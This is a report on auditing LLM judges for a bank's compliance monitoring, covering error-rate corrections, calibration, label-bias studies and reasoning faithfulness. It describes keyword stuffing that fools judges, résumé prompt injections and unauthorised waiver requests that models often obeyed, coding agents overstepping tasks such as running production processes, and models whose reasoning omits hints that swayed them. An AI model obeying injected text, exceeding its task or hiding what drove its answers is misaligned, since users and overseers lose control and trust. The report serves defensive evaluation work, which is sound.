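The bank would get a better estimate from the 1,000 expert labels alone than from either of the simpler corrections, and PPI++ improves on the labels only slightly. The judge is much more useful for finding breaches than for counting them. An expert who reads the 585 messages it flagged will find 90 breaches, compared with about six in 585 random messages.

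The comparison favours the judge more when breaches are common. Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using expert labels alone, assuming the judge can rate unlimited messages. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the best case, where half the items are positive. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, but the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

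A clear advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the breach rate in the labelled set doesn't have to match the rate in the monthly messages. If the bank adds known breaches until they make up half the set, the judge will flag 47.5% of it and appear to undercount by 2.5 points. Basic prediction-powered inference would then add 2.5 points to 5.85% and report 8.35%, unless the bank reweighted the set. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1%. But the method requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and Lee and colleagues warn that differences in the length or style of the texts can change them.

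### Comparing two chatbots

That assumption is especially risky in benchmarking. Suppose two chatbots each mislead customers in 1% of their messages, but the judge's specificity is 95% on the first chatbot's style and 94% on the second's. If the bank measures the judge's error rates on the first chatbot and uses them to correct both results, the corrected rates will be 1.0% and 2.2%, and the second chatbot will look twice as bad only because the judge wrongly flags more of its acceptable messages.

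Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data when comparing the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 12 to 13 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates put it 22 and 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

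Fiedler recommends checking the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, Se + Sp − 1, for each model before comparing models. This denominator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and dividing by a small value magnifies every error. For one judge, the index was 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the check would have clearly revealed the problem. The check can miss other problems, however. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the index looked reasonable and didn't differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction still ranked Gemma lower with high confidence.

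He wants reports to state whether the scores are raw or corrected, which method and labels produced them, and what the confidence interval covers. When the index is low or differs between models, he advises making a weaker claim, and warns against picking whichever method gives the most favourable result.

### Principle-Bench: judging broad conduct rules

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tests LLM judges on two broad conduct standards from the FCA. One requires promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading. The other, part of the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

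The benchmark, Principle-Bench, contains 168 synthetic promotions for cryptoassets. Sarkar summarised public FCA material and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write promotions based on the summaries. Each prompt told the model whether the promotion should comply, and this became the correct answer. Sarkar had fixed and timestamped the rubric beforehand. There are four tests:

1. Accuracy, on 100 ordinary promotions, with 20 reserved for tuning.
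2. Robustness to paraphrase, on 30 rewrites that share at most five content words with any of the rubric's example phrases.
3. Robustness to keyword stuffing, on 28 promotions with at least three inserted phrases that suggest the opposite verdict.
4. Calibration, which is how well the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The other ten promotions are borderline cases. The main judge was gpt-oss-120b itself, at temperature zero.

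| | Fair, clear and not misleading | Consumer Duty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on ordinary texts | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy on stuffed texts | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Calibration error after correction | 0.040 | 0.096 |

The judge handled paraphrases well, but its accuracy on the Consumer Duty fell by 47 points when short factual claims, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", were inserted into promotions that still broke the standard. The judge accepted these claims as evidence and passed the promotions. Sarkar calls this compliance theatre, because a firm could use the right phrases without changing what it does.

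The fall in accuracy is probably real, but its size is uncertain. An accuracy of 0.27 fits 4 correct verdicts out of 15, which gives a confidence interval from about 11% to 52%. Only Sarkar checked the labels. Outside experts might dispute the labels on some of the stuffed cases, because a statement that the client can absorb a total loss would matter under the Consumer Duty if it were true.

Sarkar used a second judge from a different model family, Kimi K2.6, to try to rule out a fault in the texts. The two judges agreed at close to chance level on the stuffed Consumer Duty texts (kappa 0.16), and Sarkar concludes that the fault lies in the model. That doesn't follow, because judges can also disagree when the texts are ambiguous or the labels are wrong. Even on the ordinary Consumer Duty texts, kappa was only 0.49.

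The accuracy figures also leave out replies that the software couldn't read, which made up 7–16% of the ordinary cases. In a live pipeline, the bank would have to send those messages to a person or count them as errors.

### Calibration and Platt scaling

If a judge is 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Expected calibration error, the measure in the table, groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Before correction, the judge's calibration error was between 0.22 and 0.27, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 to 27 points.

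Sarkar reduced this with Platt scaling, which converts a raw score s into a new one:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

The numbers a and b come from fitting the curve to labelled examples, here the 20 reserved promotions. If a = 3 and b = −1.85, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.70 and one of 0.50 becomes 0.41. The order of the scores doesn't change, so Platt scaling can't help when the judge ranks a stuffed promotion above an honest one. It can still show that a threshold is in the wrong place. On the ordinary Consumer Duty texts, the judge ranked a compliant promotion above a non-compliant one about 98% of the time, yet got only 74% of verdicts right. A different threshold might have fixed many of those errors.

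The bank couldn't reuse Sarkar's correction, because about half of the ordinary promotions broke the rule, compared with 1% of the bank's messages. A score that means a 70% chance of a breach when half the texts are breaches would mean only about a 2% chance when one in a hundred is. The bank would have to fit the curve to its own messages.

### An exact explanation of a poor verdict

Sarkar also built an alternative to the judge, called CECA, whose reasoning an auditor can check by calculation. It breaks each standard into topics, such as the fairness of fees, and gives each topic good and bad example phrases. CECA converts the promotion and the examples into lists of numbers, and scores the promotion higher the closer it is to the good examples and the further it is from the bad ones. To explain a verdict, it removes each example in turn and recalculates the score, which shows the auditor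 how much that example contributed.

An exact account of how a system reached its verdict is useful for an audit, but it doesn't make the verdict correct. With numbers from general-purpose language software, CECA got 50% of the ordinary promotions right, no better than guessing. A version that counted keywords got only 52–54%. In that version, removing the most influential example moved the score ten times as much as removing a random one, but changed the verdict in only 4% of cases.

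A combined system used the keyword counter first and called the language model only when the counter's confidence was low, which happened in 89% of cases. It was right on 80% of ordinary promotions, compared with 85% for the language model alone. It got every verdict wrong on keyword-stuffed texts for the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard, because the added keywords raised the counter's confidence and the system never called the language model. A bank that screens messages with a simple filter before using a judge could have the same weakness.

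### RAND's stress tests

Principle-Bench's tests are specific to its two standards. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built a more general tool at the research organisation RAND, described in *Judge Reliability Harness*. It uses a language model to rewrite texts with known labels. Some rewrites should reverse the judge's verdict, and others, such as a paraphrase, a longer version or extra blank lines, should leave it unchanged. A person can review the rewrites before the judge sees them.

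None of the four models tested as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model) was reliable on all four benchmarks. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national-security misuse, the judges on average detected only half of the rewrites that should have reversed the verdict.

Their tests on agent transcripts show why the bank needs to know both error rates. An AI edited 16 transcripts to break the rules and 16 to comply, and human reviewers corrected many of the edits. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged about 81% of the transcripts correctly. But Opus missed five of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged one compliant transcript, while Gemini missed two and wrongly flagged four. On these results, Gemini would suit a bank that mainly fears missed breaches, although 32 transcripts are too few to establish a lasting difference.

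Dev and colleagues also conclude that layout changes harm judges more than wording changes do. The evidence is weak because most tests used only ten original texts, and the scores measure whether the judge gave the expected answer, not whether the rewrite changed its answer. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score 37.5% of the time when nothing had changed, and 35%, 52.5% and 40% of the time with the three layout changes. The judges did poorly even on the unchanged essays, so layout can't explain all of the low scores.

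### Severity scores and thresholds

Some judges rate how serious a problem is instead of returning pass or fail. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as judges of 2,904 sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Researchers had an AI insert faults such as leaked passwords or unauthorised deletions into real sessions, and the judges scored the severity from 1 to 10. "Calibration" here means how closely these scores matched reference scores and does not involve stated confidence.

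In one session, an agent ran a live production process when its task was only to fix a bug and write tests. In another, it saved a website token that was public by design.

| Judge | Production run | Public token |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

With an alert threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both sessions and Opus would flag neither. Opus ranks the two sessions correctly, so a threshold of 4 or 5 would separate them with Opus as the judge. The bank therefore can't keep its old threshold when it changes judges. Two cases are too few to show which model is better overall.

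Apollo found that averaging the scores of different models worked better than running one model several times, because repetition doesn't remove a model's usual bias. The best combinations used models from different companies. Scores from Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely than any model's scores agreed with the reference scores, so a second Claude judge adds little independent confirmation.

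The results should be read cautiously because other language models produced the reference scores. Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand, but a judge may still have scored well by sharing the reference models' tendencies. Apollo, which builds such monitors, also advises treating the results as measures of agreement with its reference scores, not as absolute truth.

### Code makes mistakes too

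Replacing a judge with code doesn't remove the need for these checks. The ordering agent's gate was ordinary code, and it missed every defect the reviewers confirmed. Sarkar's keyword counter was also code, and it got every stuffed text wrong on one of the two standards.

Code-based checks can also reject good work. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives AI models faults in real software to fix, then runs tests to check the fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

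OpenAI found the flawed tests by examining the problems that models kept failing. The bank can do the same with its own code by having an expert read the messages that a check fails most often, starting with any that the judge considers honest.

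## Verdicts that change with labels attached to the text

The bank's judge could have low error rates on the expert-labelled sample and still treat two identical messages differently because one is tagged "drafted by chatbot". Error rates are averages, so a judge that is too harsh on tagged messages and too lenient on the rest can look accurate overall. To find this fault, the auditor has to change the label, leave everything else alone and compare the verdicts.

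If the comparison shows no difference, the judge is cue-invariant. Let X be the evidence, C the cue, V the verdict and R the properties of the rationale that the auditor can measure, such as the grounds it cites. Then for any two values c and c′ of the cue:

P(V, R | X, C = c) = P(V, R | X, C = c′)

The formula compares probabilities because verdicts also change by chance. A judge that fails the savings message in six of ten runs with the tag and six of ten without it is unstable but still cue-invariant.

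The equation must hold for each message separately. If the tag makes the judge harsher on messages about fees and more lenient on messages about loans, the average effect could be zero even though the tag distorts the verdicts on both groups. The tag also has an effect if it changes only the rationale, as when the judge fails the savings message either way but cites the missing penalty without the tag and an "impersonal tone" with it.

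### When a label counts as evidence

If the bank cuts the savings rate from 5% to 4% on 1 June, a message advertising 5% is accurate on 30 May and misleading on 2 June, so the date is evidence. The same date is a cue when the question is whether the message omits the withdrawal penalty, because the penalty applied all year. The chatbot tag is a cue under the rule on misleading statements, but it would be evidence under a rule that the bank must tell customers when a chatbot wrote to them.

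The rubric therefore has to state which fields the judge may use for each question. Otherwise an auditor who finds that a label changed a verdict can't tell whether the judge made a mistake.

Some cases are hard to settle even with a good rubric. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used sources invented by a language model to test whether citations sway judges. One answer about young birds leaving the nest included a made-up quotation from Nelson Mandela. A judge that marks this answer down may be biased against citations or may be responding to the absurd quotation. The researchers acknowledge that only a test with real citations could distinguish the two explanations.

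### Swapping the labels on two answers

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges by adding false labels to pairs of texts. The test used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and long explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below the two texts, the prompt gave the supposed origin of each, for example that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. Each model picked the better text and gave a brief reason, then judged the pair again with the labels swapped.

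In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label: the source of the text (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. They report the verdict shift rate, which measures how much the verdicts change when the labels are swapped, and the cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of rationales that mention the label.

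| Judge | Label | Texts | Verdict shift | Label mentioned |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Date | Stories | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

The shifts are in percentage points, and positive shifts favour the text labelled as newer or as written by an educated author. Gender and ethnicity labels had small effects with no consistent direction.

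How often a judge's rationales mention a label can vary independently of how often the label changes its verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts followed the date in most pairs of stories, yet its rationales never mentioned it. Qwen3 often mentioned the date and was still swayed by it. Gemma mentioned ethnicity in a quarter of its rationales without favouring either group overall. An auditor who searches the rationales for the label would therefore miss the 71-point shift in Haiku's verdicts and flag Gemma. Whether a label changed the verdict is easier to establish than what its absence from the rationale proves about the judge's reasoning.

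Haiku's 71 points on stories are a clearer failure than the factual results, because a story isn't worse for being old. A science explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and the prompt asked for correctness and clarity without telling the judge to ignore the labels. This could partly excuse the factual results, although the judge could read both explanations and check them for outdated claims.

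The two papers don't fully confirm each other either. Both report the same shifts for GPT-4o with date labels, 30 points on factual answers and 16 on stories, which suggests that the later paper reuses the earlier runs.

### What the shift rate counts

Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped. Their tables instead report how much more often the judge picks the first text when it has one label than when it has the other. GPT-4o picked the first factual answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42 of 100 when it had the 1950 label, which the table reports as a 30-point difference.

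The definition counts all pairs in which the judge's choice follows the label, whether it favors the newer label or the older one. The tables instead give the number of pairs in which the judge picks whichever text has the newer label, minus the number in which it picks whichever has the older one. GPT-4o's selection rates would fit 30 verdicts that followed the newer label and none that followed the older, but they would also fit 58 and 28, for a total of 86. The share of verdicts that depended on the label could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 86%. Likewise, Gemma's zero for ethnicity could mean that no verdict changed or that equal numbers changed in each direction.

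The uncertainty from testing only n = 100 pairs depends on the same two counts. The standard error of the net shift is:

√( ((a + b)/n − ((a − b)/n)²) / n )

For GPT-4o, this gives a 95% margin of about 9 points if all the flips went one way and about 17 points if 86 pairs flipped. A 30-point shift is clearly above zero in both cases.

Smaller shifts are much less certain. In the 2026 paper, GPT-4o preferred factual answers labeled "human" to those labeled "language model" by 6 points. If ten verdicts flipped one way and four the other, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank experts above humans, humans above language models, and language models above unknown sources. The direction is fairly consistent, but on factual answers most steps in that ranking are only 3 to 7 points. GPT-4o's preference for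 an expert over an unknown source was larger, at 18 points.

One advantage of a net figure is that random changes tend to cancel out. A plain count of flips includes random changes, so Lukassen and colleagues measure a baseline on repeated prompts, as *JudgeSense* does. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on a repeat from the share that change with the cue, and call the result the excess.

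Suppose the bank tests 1,000 messages. When it reruns them unchanged, 30 verdicts differ. When it replaces the tag "drafted by employee" with "drafted by chatbot", 40 messages go from pass to fail and 35 go from fail to pass. The net shift is half a percentage point, so the monthly breach rate hardly changes. But 7.5% of verdicts changed, compared with 3% on the rerun. The tag itself therefore altered about 45 verdicts, or slightly more, since chance sometimes reverses a change the tag caused.

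### From a label to a ranking

In benchmarking, a net shift directly distorts the result. Many benchmarks convert wins and losses into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, on which the gap between two systems is:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / loss rate)

Two equally good chatbots would each win half of their comparisons, so the Elo gap between them would be zero. If the judge always sees one labeled new and the other old, and the labels have a symmetric net effect of 30 percentage points, the "new" chatbot gains 15 percentage points and wins 65% of the time. The labels alone then create a gap of 400 × log₁₀(65/35), or about 108 Elo points.

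GPT-4o's results match this example. The answer with the 2025 label won 72% of comparisons when it came first and 58% when it came second, for an average of 65%. Claude 3 Haiku's shift of 71 points would produce a gap of about 308.

Nobody would label a real chatbot's answers "1950", and the studies don't show how much a realistic difference, such as 2024 against 2026, would matter. A benchmarking team can avoid the problem by hiding the labels or giving each chatbot each label equally often. Balancing the labels doesn't help in compliance monitoring, where each verdict counts on its own.

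### Newer judges

The models in these two studies, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, came out in the first half of 2024, and much better models have since replaced them. Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In most of the tests, the judge compared two answers, one of them known to be better, before and after the researchers added a cue. They counted a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess was above five verdicts in 100.

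By this standard, none of the 2026 judges was biased by the order of the answers, by the name of a famous model, or by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. The excess for order was at most 6 per 100, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older models. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claimed 90% majority and wrote that popularity doesn't make an answer accurate. Every prompt told the judges to ignore order, length and names, which the label-swap studies didn't do. These clearer instructions may account for some of the improvement, but they can't account for all of it, because the older models received them too.

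An emotional tone and a citation on the better answer still changed many verdicts. The effect of tone is hard to interpret because the language model that rewrote the answers to sound sad or angry may also have made them less clear.

The effect of a cue also depends on which answer carries it. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. These models tended to favour the answer without a citation. Putting the citation on the worse answer raised a typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and putting it on the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. If the citation had been tested only on the worse answer, this bias would have looked like good judgement.

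Decision models bring back some of the old biases, though a bank may be tempted to use them because the 2026 language models cost 37 times as much per verdict. A claim of majority support changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for two decision models built on it. The decision models' probabilities are a partial guide to which verdicts cues will flip. In most tests, cues flipped 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9, though tone and citations also flipped confident verdicts.

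Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found label effects in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, three of the newest models. He asked each model to mark the writing quality of four of his own documents from 0 to 10, and changed only the filename, which named no author, a person (Sergey or Chen) or a chatbot. Each model marked each document 152 times under each of six filenames, which gave 10,944 marks.

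On average, the labels changed marks by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the effects on single documents could be much larger and went in both directions. Naming a rival chatbot as the author raised Sonnet's mark for an essay on Welsh chess by 0.77 points and lowered its mark for a teaching assignment by 0.11. Gemini's marks were 0.05 points lower on average with the name "Chen" than with "Sergey", but 0.24 higher for an exam answer and 0.35 lower for a book extract. An audit that looked only at averages would have found almost no effect of the name on Gemini's marks.

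Four documents are too few to show how common this is, so Popov repeated the test on 90 texts written by language models. He divided the variation due to labels into a part common to all texts and a part specific to each text. The text-specific part was more than a third of the total for Sol and Argon and about four-fifths for Sonnet. If the bank corrected every mark by the average label effect, much of the bias would therefore remain.

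He also found that a label's effect can depend on how the document reaches the judge. For the exam answer, a filename naming Claude raised Sonnet's average mark by 0.69 points when the filename was part of the prompt. When Sonnet read uploaded files through a different Claude set-up, the same label lowered the mark by 0.28. This was a small side test on one document, but it is another reason to test the whole pipeline.

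A label can bias an LLM judge without naming a specific author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of 20 story ideas that models had chosen from a fixed list, so there was no writing style to recognise. The prompt called each set either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the effect was nearly the same whether the label was true or false. All ten judges showed this bias. A bank that uses the same model to write and judge messages shouldn't tell the judge that it wrote them.

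The bank can also introduce a cue through the few worked examples with verdicts that many prompts include. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied the share of examples marked acceptable. When most examples were marked acceptable, the judge accepted far more answers, which raised the measured accuracy of the system under test by up to 26.8 points. Marking most examples as unacceptable had no comparable effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four different sets, but it tested only yes-or-no verdicts.

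### An audit of AI hiring systems

In hiring, the label can be a person's name, and the verdict can affect who gets a job. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, audited four openly available models as screeners of job applications: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. For each of 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to surgeon, they had GPT-5.6 write a fictional résumé that met all the required qualifications. They then made 14 variants of each résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 résumés. Fifteen experts compared some pairs of résumés, and about 80% of their judgements agreed with the intended order.

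The researchers first checked whether the judges responded to the evidence. After they removed three required qualifications from the résumés, scores from 0 to 100 fell for all 14 jobs with three of the models and for 13 with MiniMax. Yes-or-no decisions were much less sensitive. Nemotron shortlisted the weakened résumé less often than the original for only two jobs, and MiniMax for only five. MiniMax lowered its average score for one software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 but shortlisted the weaker résumé every time. An auditor should consider this when reading any test of names, because a judge that shortlists nearly everyone will shortlist all names at nearly the same rate.

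Roy and colleagues tested each résumé under 80 Indian names, only some of which had surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. They found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of surname, but individual scores sometimes differed widely. GPT-OSS gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same weakened résumé, and Nemotron had a gap of the same size in favour of a surname from a protected group. The researchers picked these pairs after seeing the results, and the widest gaps among so many scores may be due to chance.

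Roy and colleagues also tested 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States. Three models showed no significant differences between groups, but Nemotron showed 29. For the same surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. They summarise their name tests as finding little or no bias in any of the models, which understates the differences Nemotron showed. They rightly warn that the absence of a significant difference doesn't prove that a model is neutral.

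The order of the résumés had a much clearer effect. All four judges picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

This seems to conflict with the tiny order effects that Lukassen and colleagues found in other 2026 models, but both the models and the tasks differ. Cues generally have more influence on close calls, such as a choice between two résumés that are identical except for a few lines. A bank therefore can't assume that order won't affect its judge just because it barely affected another model on easier pairs. It should run each comparison in both orders and send the pair to a person if the results disagree.

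In another part of the audit, the same words were a valid instruction or an irrelevant one, depending on who wrote them. A recruiter may ask for an assessment, but only an authorised administrator may waive a required qualification. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models followed 65% of unauthorised requests to waive a requirement and shortlist the candidate. Stating who had permission reduced this to 6%, and also marking which text came from the user reduced it to about 1%. With both protections in place, three of the four models still followed every authorised request, so they weren't just refusing every request.

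Applicants can also put instructions to the judge model in their résumés. Without protection, three of the four models often followed them. Telling the model to treat the résumé only as evidence, and clearly marking the résumé text, helped a great deal with some models, but Nemotron still followed many of the instructions. The paper advises against relying on the prompt alone and recommends using ordinary software to verify who is making a request and enforce limits on what they may change.

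Roy and colleagues also compared the reasons the judges gave before and after these attempts. In all 93 cases where the decision changed as the attacker wanted, the justification had new problems, such as listing a missing qualification as met. New problems appeared in eight of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. A test that compared only verdicts would have missed those eight.

The audit shows how these four models respond to controlled changes. It used synthetic résumés and didn't include real recruiters or hiring outcomes, so it can't be used to estimate how many real applicants the models would treat unfairly.

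### Removing the label

The simplest protection is to keep the cue out of the judge's prompt. The bank's software can strip the tag, the sender's name and the filename before building the prompt, and Popov suggests scrambling such data for the same reason. This takes almost no effort and works even for labels that nobody thought to test.

Removing the label can leave other cues to who wrote a message. An employee may sign the last line, and a chatbot's style may be recognisable without a tag. Roy and colleagues similarly caution that a résumé without a name can still reveal the applicant's background through other details. The bank should therefore repeat the label test with the cues that remain in the text.

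Dates need more care because the judge may need them as evidence. For the savings message, ordinary code can use the date to look up the product terms that applied that day, then send the judge the message and those terms without the date. The judge can still detect that the advertised 5% is wrong, but a recent date can no longer influence its verdict in the message's favour.

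## Whether the explanation names the evidence that decided the verdict

Even when the bank has removed every label from the prompt, its compliance officer needs to know why a message failed, and usually the only explanation is the judge's own rationale. The officer can check that rationale against the product terms, but even a true reason may not be the one that produced the verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which convinces people without reflecting how the model decided. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the court believes the explanation that comes with the prediction, whereas an unconvincing explanation would have made the court cautious.

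A fluent explanation doesn't prove that a language model based its verdict on the evidence it names, because the model writes explanations by choosing likely next words. "Omits the withdrawal penalty" is a plausible reason to fail a savings message, so the model may give that reason even if the omission didn't affect the verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines rule out two checks of faithfulness that the bank would naturally try. The first is having experts rate the rationales. Experts can't see how the judge reached its verdict, so their ratings measure plausibility. The second is comparing the judge's reasons with those an expert would give. If the judge failed a message for a bad reason, a faithful rationale would state that reason and wouldn't match the expert's.

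Explanations that improve readers' decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reaches its answers.

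They also oppose treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any short explanation leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful a judge's explanations are on particular kinds of input. The bank's judge might explain its verdicts on missing fees much more faithfully than its verdicts on tone.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

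In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models problems with a cue that pointed to a particular answer, such as the opinion of a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. A 2025 Anthropic study added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints while following one.

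Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on ordinary benchmark questions. Reasoning models showed it too, though less than other models.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 openly available reasoning models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in those cases and judged that it openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

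Young also used a second method, a keyword search followed by a vote of three other models on the unclear cases. The two methods often disagree:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
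| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The rate at which explanations acknowledge the professor is either mediocre or almost perfect, depending on who does the counting. One likely reason is that an explanation can mention the professor without stating that his opinion determined the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, but the difference isn't evidence of progress, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the supplier may have updated the model.

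He also ran each question only once without a hint. Some models would have switched answers even without the hint, and in those cases an explanation that leaves out the hint is accurate.

A judge's reasoning trace can also differ from the rationale it shows the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young studied 10,506 cases where a model gave the answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning trace and the visible answer for words related to the hint. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning trace in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, which Sarkar used as his main judge for financial promotions, used such words in its reasoning trace 93% of the time and in none of its 819 visible answers.

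The data in Young's first paper don't establish its suggestion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The working can run to thousands of words, so a search for "expert" or "evaluation" will find more matches there by chance. The prompt also asked the models only to select an answer, so a short reply didn't need to discuss the hint. The bank can still conclude that the visible rationale is a worse place to look for cues than the working.

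Tests with planted hints also become less informative as models improve. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested rarely followed a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, so there would be few changed verdicts to study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company acknowledges that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. The tests below don't depend on the judge following a hint.

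### Removing the cited evidence

Suppose the rationale for the savings message cites clause 7 of the product terms, which sets the withdrawal penalty. The auditor runs the judge 20 times on the original input and 20 times with clause 7 deleted. If the number of fail verdicts drops from 19 to 2, the clause contributed to the verdict. If the number stays at 19, something else was enough to fail the message.

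She can also do the reverse and keep only the message and clause 7. If the judge still fails the message, the cited evidence was sufficient. Jacovi and Goldberg describe formal versions of both tests, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and point out that the tests assume each part of the input contributes independently.

Deleting the cited evidence often fails to show whether the judge relied on it. If the terms state the penalty in clause 7 and again in a summary table, deleting only the clause won't change the verdict even if the judge relied on it, so the auditor has to delete every copy. A deletion can also change the verdict when the judge didn't rely on the clause, because terms that jump from clause 6 to clause 8 look incomplete and the judge may react to the gap. To check for this, the auditor can delete an uncited clause of about the same length. If that also changes the verdict,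 the first result is weak evidence that the judge relied on clause 7.

### Changing one fact

Changing a fact usually leaves a more natural text than deleting it. For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes such changes automatically. It finds odd behaviour in a model's answers, edits the prompt, and samples 30 new responses to each version.

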